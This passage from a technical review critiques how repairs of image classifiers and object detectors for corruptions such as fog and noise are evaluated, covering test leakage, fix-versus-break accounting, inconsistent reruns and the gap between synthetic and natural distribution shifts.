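| Target | Original (%) | ProRepair (%) | Sotoudeh and Thakur (%) | APRNN (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 23.2 / 96.3 | 81.9 / 94.5 | 30.0 / 89.4 | 56.2 / 93.7 |
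| Brightness | 39.9 / 96.3 | 83.5 / 95.3 | 45.3 / 94.8 | 65.8 / 93.6 |
| Motion blur | 73.4 / 96.3 | 87.8 / 93.7 | 73.9 / 88.3 | 78.6 / 91.2 |
| Shot noise | 95.2 / 96.3 | 95.7 / 97.1 | 94.7 / 95.7 | 94.0 / 95.7 |
| Average of all 15 sets | 75.3 / 96.3 | 88.1 / 95.6 | 76.7 / 93.8 | 80.3 / 93.4 |

ProRepair was the best of the guaranteed methods on these targets and the fastest, at 1.6 seconds on average. It is less clear whether the guarantee contributed to its performance. ProRepair trains the early layers by gradient descent, so the natural baseline is ordinary fine-tuning of the same layers on the same 100 images, but Ma and colleagues didn't include one for corruptions. In Sotoudeh and Thakur's fog experiment, plain fine-tuning on 100 lines reached 79.5%, close to ProRepair's 81.9%, though on a different network and with more examples of each digit. Ma and colleagues also tested only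 the target corruption and clean digits, so their comparison doesn't measure transfer to other corruptions.

ProRepair can also guarantee correct outputs across whole regions of inputs. It searches a region for an input that the network gets wrong, repairs the network on that input, and tries to verify the region again, splitting it where the proof fails. Ma and colleagues used this for small pixel changes and for an aircraft collision-avoidance network, where it repaired all 36 faulty versions and APRNN repaired 8. They did not apply it to regions of fog or blur. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) uses verified bounds in a similar way against discrimination, and also guarantees its repairs for specified sets of inputs.

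No method in this line of work guarantees correct answers on unseen foggy photographs, and it is hard to see how one could. The proof needs a formal statement of the right answer for every input it covers. Blends of a labelled digit can meet this requirement because they inherit the digit's label. For new photographs, the proof would need a precise description of every image that shows a dog, and networks are used for this task because no one has such a description.

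### Measured stability is not a proof

*Suppress and Diversify* uses a quantity from the mathematics of guarantees, the local Lipschitz constant, but only as a measurement. For a feature z, with ẑ as its value when corruption h has altered the image x, the paper computes

D = ‖z − ẑ‖ / ‖x − h(x)‖

If a corruption changes the pixels by 10 units and a feature by 2, the ratio of feature change to pixel change is 0.2. The paper calls the feature robust if this ratio is below a chosen threshold γ. A pathway, the chain of computation from the image to one channel, counts as robust if its average ratio over many images is below γ.

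A true Lipschitz constant K would support a guarantee because it is a limit that holds for every pair of inputs. If no class score can change by more than K times the change in the pixels, and the correct class leads by a margin m, the answer can't change while the pixel change stays below m / (2K). With K = 0.5 and a margin of 4, any change smaller than 4 is safe. The ratio D gives no such limit, because it describes only the image pairs that someone has tried. A low D also doesn't mean that a feature is useful, since a channel that always outputs zero has a ratio of zero.

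The paper's two main claims are that robust features become rarer with depth and that they help preserve accuracy under corruption. Both are based on measurements. The paper calls the second a functional dependency, but it offers no theorem and leaves a theoretical framework to future work.

The training method is also a heuristic. Early in training, it scores successive versions of the first stage's filters by how similar their responses are on clean and corrupted images, and keeps the best version. It then keeps the more stable half of those filters and replaces the rest with flipped, transposed or shuffled copies. The score has a second term, meant to favour features that separate the classes well. That term depends only on how many selection steps have passed, so it favours later filters whether or not they separate the classes well.

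The paper describes a consistent trade-off between clean and corrupted accuracy, but its results are more mixed. The table shows clean accuracy and mCE on ImageNet before and after applying the method.

| Network | Clean accuracy (%) | mCE |
|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-50 | 78.3 → 76.3 | 71.7 → 68.5 |
| ConvNeXt-base | 84.0 → 82.9 | 53.6 → 50.7 |
| ResNet-50 with AugMix | 76.2 → 74.9 | 72.8 → 68.1 |
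| MobileNetV2 | 71.4 → 71.6 | 86.2 → 84.9 |
| VGG19 | 73.9 → 75.9 | 81.6 → 79.7 |

VGG19 gained two points on clean images and also became more robust, so the method does not always reduce clean accuracy. The paper suggests that the first three networks may have lost accuracy because stable filters discard detail that helps on clean images. The method might also have lowered their accuracy by interrupting early training. Replacing the same number of filters at random would help to separate these explanations.

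## How far the repair scores can be trusted

Most scores for repairs based on small failure sets come from held-out failures. These are chosen because the original network gets them wrong, so almost any change to it looks like progress. The scoring images can also come from the same photographs as the images used for the repair.

### Every new network fixes something

Suppose 10,000 noisy images include 4,000 that every network gets right, 4,000 that every network gets wrong, and 2,000 borderline ones that a network gets right half of the time, depending on chance events in its training. Two networks trained in the same way will both score about 50%. The first fails on 5,000 images, 1,000 of them borderline. The second gets about 500 of those 1,000 right, so it appears to repair 10% of the first network's failures. But it also gets about 500 images wrong that the first got right, so neither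 network is more robust.

The preliminary experiment in *DARTSRepair* follows this pattern. The new network fixed 14.06% of the held-out failures, but accuracy under noise rose only from 32.58% to 33.06%, a net gain of 240 of the 50,000 noisy images. If the network fixed the same share of the 1,000 failures that guided the search, it fixed about 4,740 images in total. It must then have misclassified about 4,500, or 28%, of the images that the original network got right.

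The same calculation works for any repair. Let a be the original accuracy, r the share of failures that the repair fixes, and b the share of correct answers that it breaks. Then

change in accuracy = (1 − a) · r − a · b

Ren and colleagues repeated the experiment with larger failure sets. The table adds estimates of the fixed and broken images.

| Failures used | Held-out failures fixed (%) | Images fixed | Images broken | Accuracy under noise (%) |
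|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 14.06 | 4,740 | 4,500 | 33.06 |
| 5,000 | 15.16 | 5,110 | 3,620 | 35.57 |
| 10,000 | 11.82 | 3,980 | 2,830 | 34.89 |

The network in the last row fixed the fewest failures but was more accurate than the one in the first row, because its repair caused far fewer new errors. Ranking the two by held-out failures fixed would put the less accurate one first.

A model can get a positive repair score and still become less robust. With another search method, RobDARTS, the new network fixed 6.8% of the held-out Gaussian noise failures, but accuracy on shot noise fell from 51.1% to 42.0%. The two kinds of noise are so similar that accuracy on Gaussian noise probably fell too.

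Random guessing among ten classes would fix about 10% of the failures and break 90% of the correct answers. When Yu and colleagues tested DeepRepair on a WideResNet with Gaussian noise, five of their six baselines fixed between 10.6% and 13.1% of the failures, so the fix rate alone hardly distinguishes those five from guessing.

### Counting what a repair breaks

Some researchers in software engineering have counted broken predictions from the start, because programmers routinely check whether a bug fix has damaged something else. Sohn, Kang and Yoo (2019), in *Arachne*, presented a repair method that searches for new values for a few weights, and the search itself takes broken predictions into account. It maximises

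(patched + 1) / (loss on failures + 1) + (intact + 1) / (loss on correct inputs + 1)

Here "patched" is the number of failures that the network now gets right, and "intact" is the number of sampled correct inputs that it still gets right. If the two losses are equal, fixing one more failure counts as much as preserving one more correct answer.

Repair rates and break rates are easy to misread because the first is a percentage of the failures and the second is a percentage of the correct answers. On clean images, a network might start at 95% accuracy, and breaking 1% of its correct answers would then cancel out fixing 19% of its failures. *NeuRecover* (2022) warns similarly about repairs that fix 1% of the failures and break 1% of the correct answers.

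*RepTran* (2026) reports that, on average, its repair method for transformers fixed 74.7% of the targeted mistakes in the test data and broke 1.5% of the correct answers, while Arachne fixed 17.1% and broke 0.2%. Whether RepTran's result is better depends on how common the targeted mistake is. If the mistake affects 100 of 10,000 inputs and the network gets 9,000 right, RepTran would fix about 75 answers and break about 135 at these rates.

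A repair that fixes errors without breaking any correct answers may be possible, but finding one can take many attempts. In *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model* (2025), developers working with a company's car images ran 66 settings ten times each and found one such repair. With 660 attempts, one may succeed by luck, so the chosen repair needs to be tested again on images that were not used to choose it.

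Overall scores can also hide losses on particular classes. If there are ten equally common classes, and a repair gains one point of accuracy on each of nine but loses nine points on the tenth, overall accuracy does not change. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (2026) checks whether backdoor repairs that look good on the usual measures still lose accuracy on particular classes. These repairs remove hidden triggers that an attacker has planted in a network.

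### Copies of the same photograph

Each CIFAR-10 test photograph appears once in the clean test set and 75 times in CIFAR-10-C, at five severities for each of 15 corruptions. Suppose a repair trains on a foggy picture of a frog with its correct label. The network may memorise that frog and then recognise it in thinner fog or in the clean photograph. Removing only the foggy training picture from the test does not prevent this, because the other copies are still there. This test leakage can inflate the scores on held-out failures, other corruptions and clean images.

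The amount of leakage depends on how many failures there are to choose from. The original network in *DARTSRepair* had about 33,700 failures under Gaussian noise, so 1,000 randomly chosen ones make up 3% of them. A held-out failure has at most four other copies with the same corruption, and the chance that at least one of them is in the failure set is at most

1 − 0.97⁴ ≈ 11%

Leakage of this kind therefore cannot explain why retraining on random failures fixed 82.9% of the held-out failures. Even if the network classified every image with a leaked label correctly, it must have classified at least 80% of the others correctly, so it did learn to handle the noise.

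Fog is different. The original network was already 91.3% accurate on foggy images, leaving only about 4,350 failures, and the repair used 23% of them. After the repair, clean accuracy rose from 96.26% to 99.32%, so errors on clean test images fell from 374 to 68. It is hard to see how adding 1,000 foggy images to 50,000 clean ones could improve accuracy on clean images in general by that much.

Leakage could explain it. A photograph that the network gets wrong when it is clear will probably also be wrong at all five strengths of fog. If so, the chance that at least one of its foggy copies is in a random 23% sample is

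1 − 0.77⁵ ≈ 73%

Most of the photographs that the network found difficult would then have been in the retraining data, with their labels. The fairest baseline for estimating the effect is the same searched architecture retrained only on clean images, which had an error rate of 2.78%. If the network learned every leaked label, its clean accuracy would rise by 73% of that error rate, or about 2.0 points. The table gives the corresponding estimate for each of the four repairs.

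| Target corruption | Share of failures used (%) | Clean accuracy without failures in retraining (%) | Clean accuracy with them (%) | Actual gain (points) | Estimated gain from leakage (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 3 | 96.83 | 97.35 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Glass blur | 5 | 96.84 | 97.15 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Pixelation | 8 | 96.55 | 97.52 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Fog | 23 | 97.22 | 99.32 | 2.1 | 2.0 |

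The estimates are close to the actual gains, so leakage is a likely explanation for the fog result, but this is an inference from only four repairs. The estimates assume that the network learned every leaked label and that Ren and colleagues drew the failures at random, although they selected them for variety. The failures are also difficult pictures, and the network may learn more from them than from ordinary ones.

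The fog repair's gains on other corruptions are doubtful for the same reason. Accuracy under changed brightness, for example, rose from 95.0% to 98.4%, but a brightened photograph looks much like the clean one. Accuracy under Gaussian noise did not rise, perhaps because heavy noise hides the details a network would use to recognise a memorised picture.

A direct check for leakage would be simple. CIFAR-10-C stores the photographs in the same order at every severity, so the photograph at position 137 reappears at 10,137, 20,137 and so on. Anyone with the repaired network and a list of the failures could measure clean accuracy separately for photographs that have a copy in the failure set and those that don't. If accuracy rose only for those with a copy, the cause would be leakage.

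### Which studies are exposed

Yu and colleagues drew their failures from all five severities of the corrupted test set, so their study has the same overlap. It matters much more for the augmentation baselines, which trained on the failures with their labels, than for DeepRepair, which used them only as style references. Any leakage would therefore have reduced DeepRepair's lead. The baselines could gain most on the mildest corruptions, because the 1,000 failures made up a larger share of all failures there. For AllConvNet, they were 22% of the failures under changed brightness and 3.5% under Gaussian noise.

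Qi and colleagues trained ArchRepair on 1,000 labelled failures from the corrupted test set. They left those images out of the scoring but do not say whether they also left out the other copies of the same photographs. Leakage could therefore account for some of ArchRepair's gains on CIFAR-10-C, and for some of the gains of the baselines that trained on the same failures.

Both groups also used test accuracy to decide which version of the original network to keep. This makes the original look slightly better than it is, which biases the comparison against the repairs.

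Other studies avoid the overlap between repair and test photographs. Zhang and colleagues made the corrupted images for AR2 from the training set, so its repairs never use a test photograph. Lee and colleagues, who compared fine-tuning different layers, used only severity 5, so each photograph appears once per corruption.

### The same method in different papers

If repair scores measured a stable property of a method, they would be similar across studies. The table compares DeepRepair with AugMix on Gaussian noise in three studies.

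| Study | Network | Measure | AugMix | DeepRepair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepRepair's own paper | WideResNet | Held-out failures fixed (%) | 65.6 | 67.8 |
| Rerun for *DARTSRepair* | Found by architecture search | Held-out failures fixed (%) | 50.4 | 29.3 |
| Rerun for *AR2* | ResNet-34 | CE, lower is better (186.0 before repair) | 68.5 | 75.2 |

DeepRepair's score fell by more than half in the first rerun, which is too much for chance variation to explain. Ren and colleagues ran the method five times and got a standard deviation of 7.1 points, which puts the average for that network between about 20% and 38%. The networks differ, and the method may suit some better than others.

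Poor training in the rerun is another possible cause. AugMix lowered clean accuracy from 96.3% to 89.8%, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues had found that it stayed about the same. DeepRepair lowered accuracy on JPEG compression from 82.7% to 63.7%, although Yu and colleagues had found that its repairs helped with other corruptions. Ren and colleagues used the default settings of both methods, which may not have suited their network. DeepRepair can probably do better than 29.3%, but a developer who uses the defaults could get a similarly poor result.

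The results differ even more for training on labelled failures. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned a WideResNet on the 50,000 training images and 1,000 Gaussian noise failures, using three common augmentation methods (Cutout, Mixup and CutMix). These fixed 11 to 13% of the held-out failures. Ren and colleagues retrained a network on the same mixture and fixed 82.9%. Both results are for Gaussian noise, so the type of corruption cannot explain the gap, and leakage is too small to explain it.

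The most likely cause is the length and type of training. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned an existing network and stopped once the validation loss had not improved for ten passes over the data, whereas the retraining in *DARTSRepair* took more than 31 hours. A network that already classifies almost all of its training images correctly may need many passes before 1,000 unusual images change it much. If so, the baselines scored low because their training stopped early, and their scores are weak evidence that a small failure set is hard to learn from.

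### Weak starting points and weak baselines

ArchRepair's results raise a different problem, because its ResNet-18 started at only 85.0% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images. The network's design may be one reason. In the version Qi and colleagues describe, the first layer and the pooling step after it each halve the width and height, which shrinks a 32-by-32-pixel image to an 8-by-8 grid before the main blocks begin. That design suits the much larger pictures in ImageNet. However, they mention using code adapted to CIFAR-10, so they may have tested a different version. Training may also have ended too early, since they stopped it after ten passes without improvement.

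Almost any further training might improve such a weak network. When Qi and colleagues trained whole networks for another 100 passes, accuracy rose from 85.0% to 85.7% for a ResNet-18 and from 85.3% to 87.4% for a ResNet-101, but fell from 85.2% to 84.8% for a ResNet-50. ArchRepair raised the ResNet-18 to 88.3%, so further training alone accounts for only a small part of its gain, at least with these settings. The accuracy after repair is also uncertain, because the paper gives 88.3% in one table and 90.2% in another, a difference more than half as large as the 3.3-point gain.

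A weak baseline can make a repair look better than it is, just as a weak original network can. In *AR2*, fine-tuning on simulated Gaussian noise lowered a CIFAR-10 network's CE on that noise only from 186.0 to 166.0, while the AR2 method lowered it to 37.0. On impulse noise, fine-tuning barely changed the CE (126.9 before and 126.7 after), which is surprising because Yin and colleagues raised accuracy on impulse noise by 29 points by training on Gaussian noise.

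Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to the alignment of activation maps, which the baseline lacks. Removing the alignment steps also halves the training steps, from 60 to 30, so the baseline may have trained less. But fine-tuning raised the clean error on CIFAR-100 from 27.4% to 31.7%, which suggests an unsuitable setting, such as the learning rate, more than too little training.

It is also unclear how many networks the baseline used. The results table's caption describes the baselines as single models, but the text calls fine-tuning a version of AR2 without alignment, which would mean one network per corruption. A single network for all 15 corruptions would have had a harder task than AR2's networks, which each handle one. Even so, training on impulse noise should have had some effect on accuracy under impulse noise. A fair test would tune the learning rate separately for the baseline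 and give it as many training steps as AR2.

### An independent comparison

The best check on such disagreements is a study by people who did not design the methods. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 repair methods, including DeepRepair and FSGMix, on five datasets. The researchers had collected 36 methods but excluded 19 that they could not reproduce or adapt to their experiments, and one that was too old. They had criticised the original studies of DeepRepair and FSGMix for using test or validation data in nonstandard ways.

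For most datasets, the researchers used half of the original test set for the repair, separate validation images to choose the best version of each repaired network, and the other half of the test set for the final score. They ran every method three times.

The results were much more modest than those in most repair papers. In just 11 of 63 cases, a method fixed more than 5% of the failures without lowering overall accuracy. Methods that change the whole network or its training data fixed 14.8% of the failures on average and broke 1.9% of all test inputs. Methods that change individual neurons fixed 7.3% of the failures and broke 1.7% of all test inputs.

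These rates again have different denominators. The CIFAR-10 network in the study misclassified 689 of 5,000 test images. Fixing 5% of those errors means 34 more correct images, and breaking 0.7% of all the test images means 35 fewer.

FSGMix did better here than its low scores in the DeepRepair study suggest. It was one of only three methods that never lowered accuracy on any dataset they could handle. Of the other two, one fixed almost nothing and the other worked on only one of the datasets. DeepRepair broke predictions on only about 0.5% of test inputs on average.

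The failures in this study were all ordinary mistakes on clean images, and its robustness tests used adversarial attacks rather than corruptions. Failures caused by noise or fog may be easier to repair, because many of them share one cause. The study is strong evidence that repair scores shrink under a careful procedure, but it doesn't show which methods best repair failures caused by corruptions. An equally careful comparison for corruptions does not seem to exist.

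### A sounder protocol

Splitting the photographs before corrupting them would prevent the leakage described above, because every copy of a photograph, clean or corrupted, would stay on the same side of the split. Sohn and colleagues did something similar in one experiment on clean images, by taking failures from one half of the test set and measuring accuracy on the other. Half of the CIFAR-10 photographs would be enough for most purposes, since even changed brightness, which caused the fewest failures in the DeepRepair study, would give AllConvNet about 2,300 failures on them. A few hundred of the photographs set aside for the repair could be used to choose the settings.

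Researchers should report how many images the repair fixed and how many it broke for the target corruption, for every other corruption and for clean images. Readers can calculate net accuracy from these counts, but net accuracy alone doesn't show how many images were fixed or broken. A breakdown by class would show whether the damage is concentrated in a few classes.

Several random seeds are necessary, and they should vary the training of the original network as well as the repair. Repairing one network five times shows how much the repair varies, but not whether it would work on another network. Copies of one photograph corrupted at five severities are also not independent tests, so error bars should be calculated with each photograph and all its copies as a single unit.

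Splitting the photographs does not remove the selection effect, because the original network still scores 0% on its own failures. Removing it requires a control network that starts from the same weights and trains for as many steps on the same data, but with 1,000 extra clean images in place of the failures. The repaired network's score on the held-out failures can then be compared with the control's score instead of with 0%. A second control, trained on 1,000 corrupted images chosen regardless of whether the original network got them wrong, could show whether the failures are more useful than other examples of the same corruption.

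The retraining with altered clean images in *DARTSRepair* comes closest to the first control. Compared with that retraining, random failures added about 25 points (82.9% against 58.4%), much less than a comparison with 0% suggests. Computing time is the main obstacle to running such controls. Retraining took about 31.5 hours per network in that study, so five controls would take almost 160 hours on the same hardware.

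## Evidence from natural images, other tasks and large pretrained models

Almost every repair described so far was trained and tested on corruptions from the same simulator. Real fog hides distant objects more than near ones, and real cameras often have several faults at once. A repair that works on the benchmark could therefore fail in use.

### Synthetic and natural shifts

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 existing ImageNet models under 213 conditions to find out whether models that resist simulated corruptions also cope with natural shifts, meaning differences between collections of unmodified images. Their main example of a natural shift is ImageNetV2, a new test set that other researchers built by repeating the original ImageNet procedure.

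More accurate models tend to do better on every test set, so comparing raw scores would mostly rank the models by clean accuracy. Taori and colleagues therefore fitted a trend through 78 ordinary models. It gives β(x), the accuracy on the shifted images that one would expect from a model with clean accuracy x. The effective robustness of a model is what it achieves beyond that:

ρ = (accuracy on the shifted images) − β(clean accuracy)

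Suppose ordinary models with 76% clean accuracy get 63% of the new photographs right, and those with 78% get 65%. A repair that moves a network from 76% and 63% to 78% and 65% makes it more accurate, but its effective robustness is still zero. Taori and colleagues call the two-point gain on the new photographs relative robustness, and they want a useful method to improve both relative and effective robustness. ArchRepair's gains on CIFAR-10-C often came with better clean accuracy, so some of those gains might not count as effective robustness.

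Clean accuracy predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly. Several models had high effective robustness to simulated corruptions, but this had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. Training on larger and more varied datasets was the only method that helped with several natural shifts, and it did not help much. The best model trained this way reduced the drop in accuracy on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 points, but another, trained on 300 million images, was slightly less accurate on ImageNetV2 than its clean accuracy predicted.

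These figures average over many corruptions. Some single corruptions, such as brightness and Gaussian blur, predicted natural robustness better than the average did. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* selects groups of corruptions that predict natural robustness better than existing benchmarks do.

For repair, the choice of natural images matters more than the correlation. ImageNetV2 contains ordinary photographs of other objects in other scenes, and there is little reason to expect a repair for noise to help with those. The result is good evidence that a high score on ImageNet-C does not show general robustness, but it provides little evidence about whether a repair for simulated fog works in real fog.

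### Real blur, new cameras and new countries

Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) responded in *The Many Faces of Robustness* by testing models on real images closer to the benchmark's corruptions. They collected 1,000 blurry photographs of ImageNet objects from Flickr. Four types of method helped on ImageNet-C (larger models, more training data, self-attention layers and varied data augmentation), and all four also helped on the real blur.

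They also built ImageNet-R, which contains 30,000 images of paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions of ImageNet objects, and a collection of shopfront images from Google Street View. Each shopfront test set differs from the training images in one respect, such as the camera or the country. The table gives error rates for a ResNet-50 under different kinds of training. DeepAugment, which the paper introduced, alters each image by passing it through a second network whose weights have been deliberately distorted.

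| Training | ImageNet, same 200 classes (%) | ImageNet-R (%) | Shopfronts, no shift (%) | Shopfronts, older camera (%) | Shopfronts, France (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9 | 63.9 | 27.2 | 28.6 | 56.7 |
| Speckle noise | 8.1 | 62.1 | 28.5 | 29.5 | 57.4 |
| Style transfer | 8.9 | 58.5 | 29.9 | 31.3 | 59.3 |
| AugMix | 7.1 | 58.9 | 26.6 | 28.0 | 55.4 |
| DeepAugment | 7.5 | 57.8 | 30.5 | 31.2 | 59.1 |

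Augmentation clearly helped on ImageNet-R, where textures change, but did almost nothing for the shopfronts. AugMix had the lowest error with the older camera. However, the change of camera raised its error by 1.4 points, exactly as much as it raised the ordinary network's, so its advantage came from being more accurate before the change.

Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that these methods help with shifts in texture and fine image detail, but not with shifts in what the picture contains. Noise and blur are shifts of the first kind. Taori and colleagues also examined ImageNet-R and found that DeepAugment combined with AugMix had an effective robustness of 11.2 points on it, so the two groups disagree more about which images should represent the real world than about the results.

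The reply also warns about measuring robustness by the gap between clean and shifted error. Adversarial training narrowed that gap on ImageNet-R from 56.0 to 43.5 points, but only because clean error rose more (from 7.9% to 25.1%) than error on ImageNet-R (from 63.9% to 68.6%).

### Real weather

More recently, *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) tested networks trained on the Cityscapes dataset to label every pixel of a street scene. It measured each network's performance on Cityscapes images with simulated corruptions of severity 3 and on ACDC, a collection of similar scenes photographed in fog, rain or snow, or at night. The table shows the correlation between the two scores across networks.

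| Simulated corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | ACDC | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Simulated snow looks quite unlike real snow to a person, yet the networks' performance on it predicted their ranking on real snow well. Simulated fog was a poor guide to real fog, and simulated frost was a better one. The weak result for night is less surprising, because the benchmark's brightness corruption makes pictures lighter.

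Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that simulated corruptions are a reliable stand-in for real conditions on average, so researchers don't need to collect real images. That conclusion seems too strong for fog. The correlations also compare raw scores, without the correction for clean accuracy that Taori and colleagues made. A network that labels clear streets well will probably do better in both simulated and real snow, which alone could produce a high correlation. The 0.76 here and the 0.24 on ImageNetV2 therefore measure different things.

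Better simulation might narrow the difference. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for counting people in crowds, adjusts its artificial rain and snow until selected appearance statistics fall between the 10th and 90th percentiles of those in real weather photographs. The paper notes that this checks how the images look but doesn't test whether models would rank in the same order in real weather.

### What comparisons and repairs can each show

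All of these studies except the augmentation experiments compare existing models. Such comparisons can cover hundreds of networks, including some that no university could afford to retrain. They can also show that a whole field's progress on one benchmark was not matched by progress elsewhere, which no single repair could show.

Correlations across models cannot show what would happen if someone changed one model. Taori and colleagues found that models that were more accurate under Gaussian blur tended to be more robust to new photographs, yet models trained on Gaussian blur were not substantially more robust to those photographs. Something else about the models, perhaps their training data or size, may have produced both kinds of robustness.

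Unlike a comparison across models, a controlled repair changes only one thing about a network. Any change in accuracy must therefore come from the repair or from chance, and a control run can measure how much accuracy varies by chance. But the result holds for one network, one corruption and one set of images, and may not hold for others. A weak correlation across models doesn't rule out a useful repair. Networks' accuracy in real fog could differ mainly because of their training data, even if training any one of them on simulated fog would improve that network's accuracy in real fog.

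The direct test would be to repair a network with simulated fog and measure its accuracy on real foggy and clear photographs before and after the repair. The work on generated driving scenes described earlier is close to this test, since a network trained on artificial weather did well on real adverse scenes, but it did not start from a set of failures.

### Repairing object detectors

Yue's (2023) master's thesis at the University of Alberta, *An Empirical Study to Repair Deep Object Detectors*, extended repair to a harder task, object detection. An object detector draws a box around each object in a picture and labels it. It can miss an object, detect one that isn't there, mislabel an object or misplace its box, so its output for a picture is rarely completely right or wrong.

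The standard score for object detectors is average precision (AP), which is high when a detector finds the objects without adding false ones. A predicted box counts as correct if its class is right and it overlaps the true box enough. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If two boxes of 10 by 10 pixels are shifted two pixels sideways from each other, they share 80 pixels and cover 120, so the overlap is 0.67. This passes a threshold of 0.5 but not one of 0.75. On COCO, the dataset of everyday scenes that Yue used, AP is an average over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

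Yue counts a corrupted picture as a failure if the detector's AP on it is lower than on the same picture before corruption. The original detector can therefore score above zero on its failures, whereas a classifier's accuracy on its failures starts at zero. RetinaNet, for example, had an AP of 36.6 on clean images and 16.3 on failures under Gaussian noise. The definition also requires a clean copy of every failure. The thesis is about repairing detectors using failures met in operation, where clean copies may not exist, since a camera in fog records no clear version of the same scene. Its experiments simulate the failures with the 15 standard corruptions at severity 3.

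The study covers seven detectors and seven repair methods, with 1,000 failures for each repair. Two of the methods are plain fine-tuning, one on the failures alone and the other on failures and clean images together. A third trains a network to remove noise from each picture before it reaches the detector. A fourth, a simplified DeepRepair without the AugMix step, applies the style of the failures to the COCO training images. Of the remaining three, one blends pairs of images, one combines four images into a collage and one recalibrates the normalisation layers.

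The table shows results for one detector, Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone. Each cell gives the relative change in AP, first on held-out failures and then on clean images.

| Corruption | Failures and clean images (%) | Failures alone (%) | Noise removal (%) | Simplified DeepRepair (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | +36 / −2 | +35 / −4 | +63 / −7 | +4 / −1 |
| Defocus blur | +30 / −3 | +29 / −5 | −6 / −6 | −4 / −1 |
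| Zoom blur | +101 / −7 | +83 / −15 | −15 / −5 | −3 / 0 |
| Fog | +18 / −3 | +21 / −5 | −17 / −8 | +13 / −1 |
| Contrast | +36 / −3 | +38 / −6 | −23 / −7 | +32 / −1 |
| Pixelation | +175 / −4 | +181 / −11 | +62 / −5 | −20 / 0 |

The large percentage gains here reflect low starting points. Yue also reports the change in the average of clean and failure AP, which lets us calculate failure AP relative to the detector's original clean AP. On pixelated failures, the repair raised AP from about 28% of the original clean AP to about 76%. Under Gaussian noise, it raised AP from about 44% to 60%.

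Fine-tuning on both failures and clean images had the best average score in 72 of the 105 combinations of detector and corruption. Noise removal had the best average score in all 21 combinations that involved noise and in no others. Adding clean images mattered most for DETR, a transformer-based detector. It lost 41% of its clean AP after fine-tuning on zoom blur failures alone, compared with 7% when fine-tuning included clean images.

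Another of Yue's experiments, on RetinaNet with Gaussian noise, helps explain why DeepRepair performed poorly. Yue replaced the style transfer with the true noise function, which a developer facing an unknown corruption would not have.

| Training images | AP on failures | AP on clean images |
|---|---|---|
| None (original detector) | 16.3 | 36.6 |
| 1,000 failures, eight passes | 21.4 | 35.8 |
| 118,287 images with transferred style, one pass | 16.9 | 36.3 |
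| 8,000 images with true noise, one pass | 21.6 | 36.0 |
| 118,287 images with true noise, one pass | 24.6 | 36.3 |

Style transfer evidently failed to reproduce the noise. With an accurate simulator, the same procedure gained 8.3 points on failures and lost only 0.3 on clean images. The second and fourth rows suggest that the small number of failures was not the main limit on performance. Eight passes over 1,000 failures did almost as well as one pass over 8,000 different noisy images, with the same amount of training on noise. The further improvement came with a much longer run on far more images.

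Yue took the failures from corrupted test images and describes the added clean data as "the corresponding clean samples". If these are the clean versions of the same photographs, and they stayed in the clean test, then the fine-tuned detectors were tested on images they had trained on, and fine-tuning lowers the clean scores more than the table shows. The held-out failures do not have this overlap, because each photograph appears only once per corruption. Yue also reports the fine-tuned detectors at the training pass with the best average score, which favours them. Yue tested every repair on its own corruption and on clean images, but not on the other 14 corruptions.

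### Choosing the training objective with a few shifted examples

*AutoFT* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) uses about as many examples to set roughly a dozen numbers as fine-tuning on 1,000 failures uses to set millions of weights. The method is meant to fine-tune CLIP on a new task without losing its ability to handle unfamiliar images, which is also the purpose of averaging the original and fine-tuned weights.

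AutoFT needs a large ordinary training set and a small labelled set from one shifted distribution, with up to 1,000 examples. For animal photographs from automatic cameras, the small set might come from a different location. The training loss is a weighted sum of nine terms:

L = w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + … + w₉L₉

Three of the terms reward correct labels in different ways. Two affect how confident the model is, two penalise large weights, and two penalise distance from CLIP's original weights. AutoFT also chooses the learning rate, the weight decay (another way to keep weights small) and the random seed. Together, these settings are φ, and the search looks for

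φ* = the φ that gives the highest accuracy on the shifted set after fine-tuning on the ordinary set

The procedure has three steps:

1. Pick values for φ, fine-tune briefly on the ordinary training set and score the result on the shifted set.
2. Repeat this many times, favouring values similar to those that have scored well.
3. Fine-tune fully with the best φ and test on shifts that played no part in the search.

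For example, a model fine-tuned with a loss that only rewards correct labels might score 70% on the shifted set, and one fine-tuned with a loss that also penalises distance from the original weights might score 74%. AutoFT would keep the second loss. It never trains the model's weights on the shifted examples, so the model cannot memorise them.

Choi and colleagues tested AutoFT on nine natural shifts, including ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, animal photographs from new camera locations and satellite images. It beat the previous best methods by 6.0 points on the animal photographs and 1.5 on the satellite images. On most benchmarks, the search added at most 5% to the compute of an ordinary fine-tuning run. If the search tried 100 settings, each trial would have used about 0.05% of the compute of a full run, so very short runs must be enough to choose between objectives.

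With 1,000 examples, a measured accuracy of 70% has a standard error of about 1.4 points. The highest score among a hundred settings will therefore be partly due to luck, especially when the random seed is also varied. This does not inflate the final scores, because they are measured on other distributions. Most repair studies do not separate the data used for selection from the data used for final evaluation in this way.

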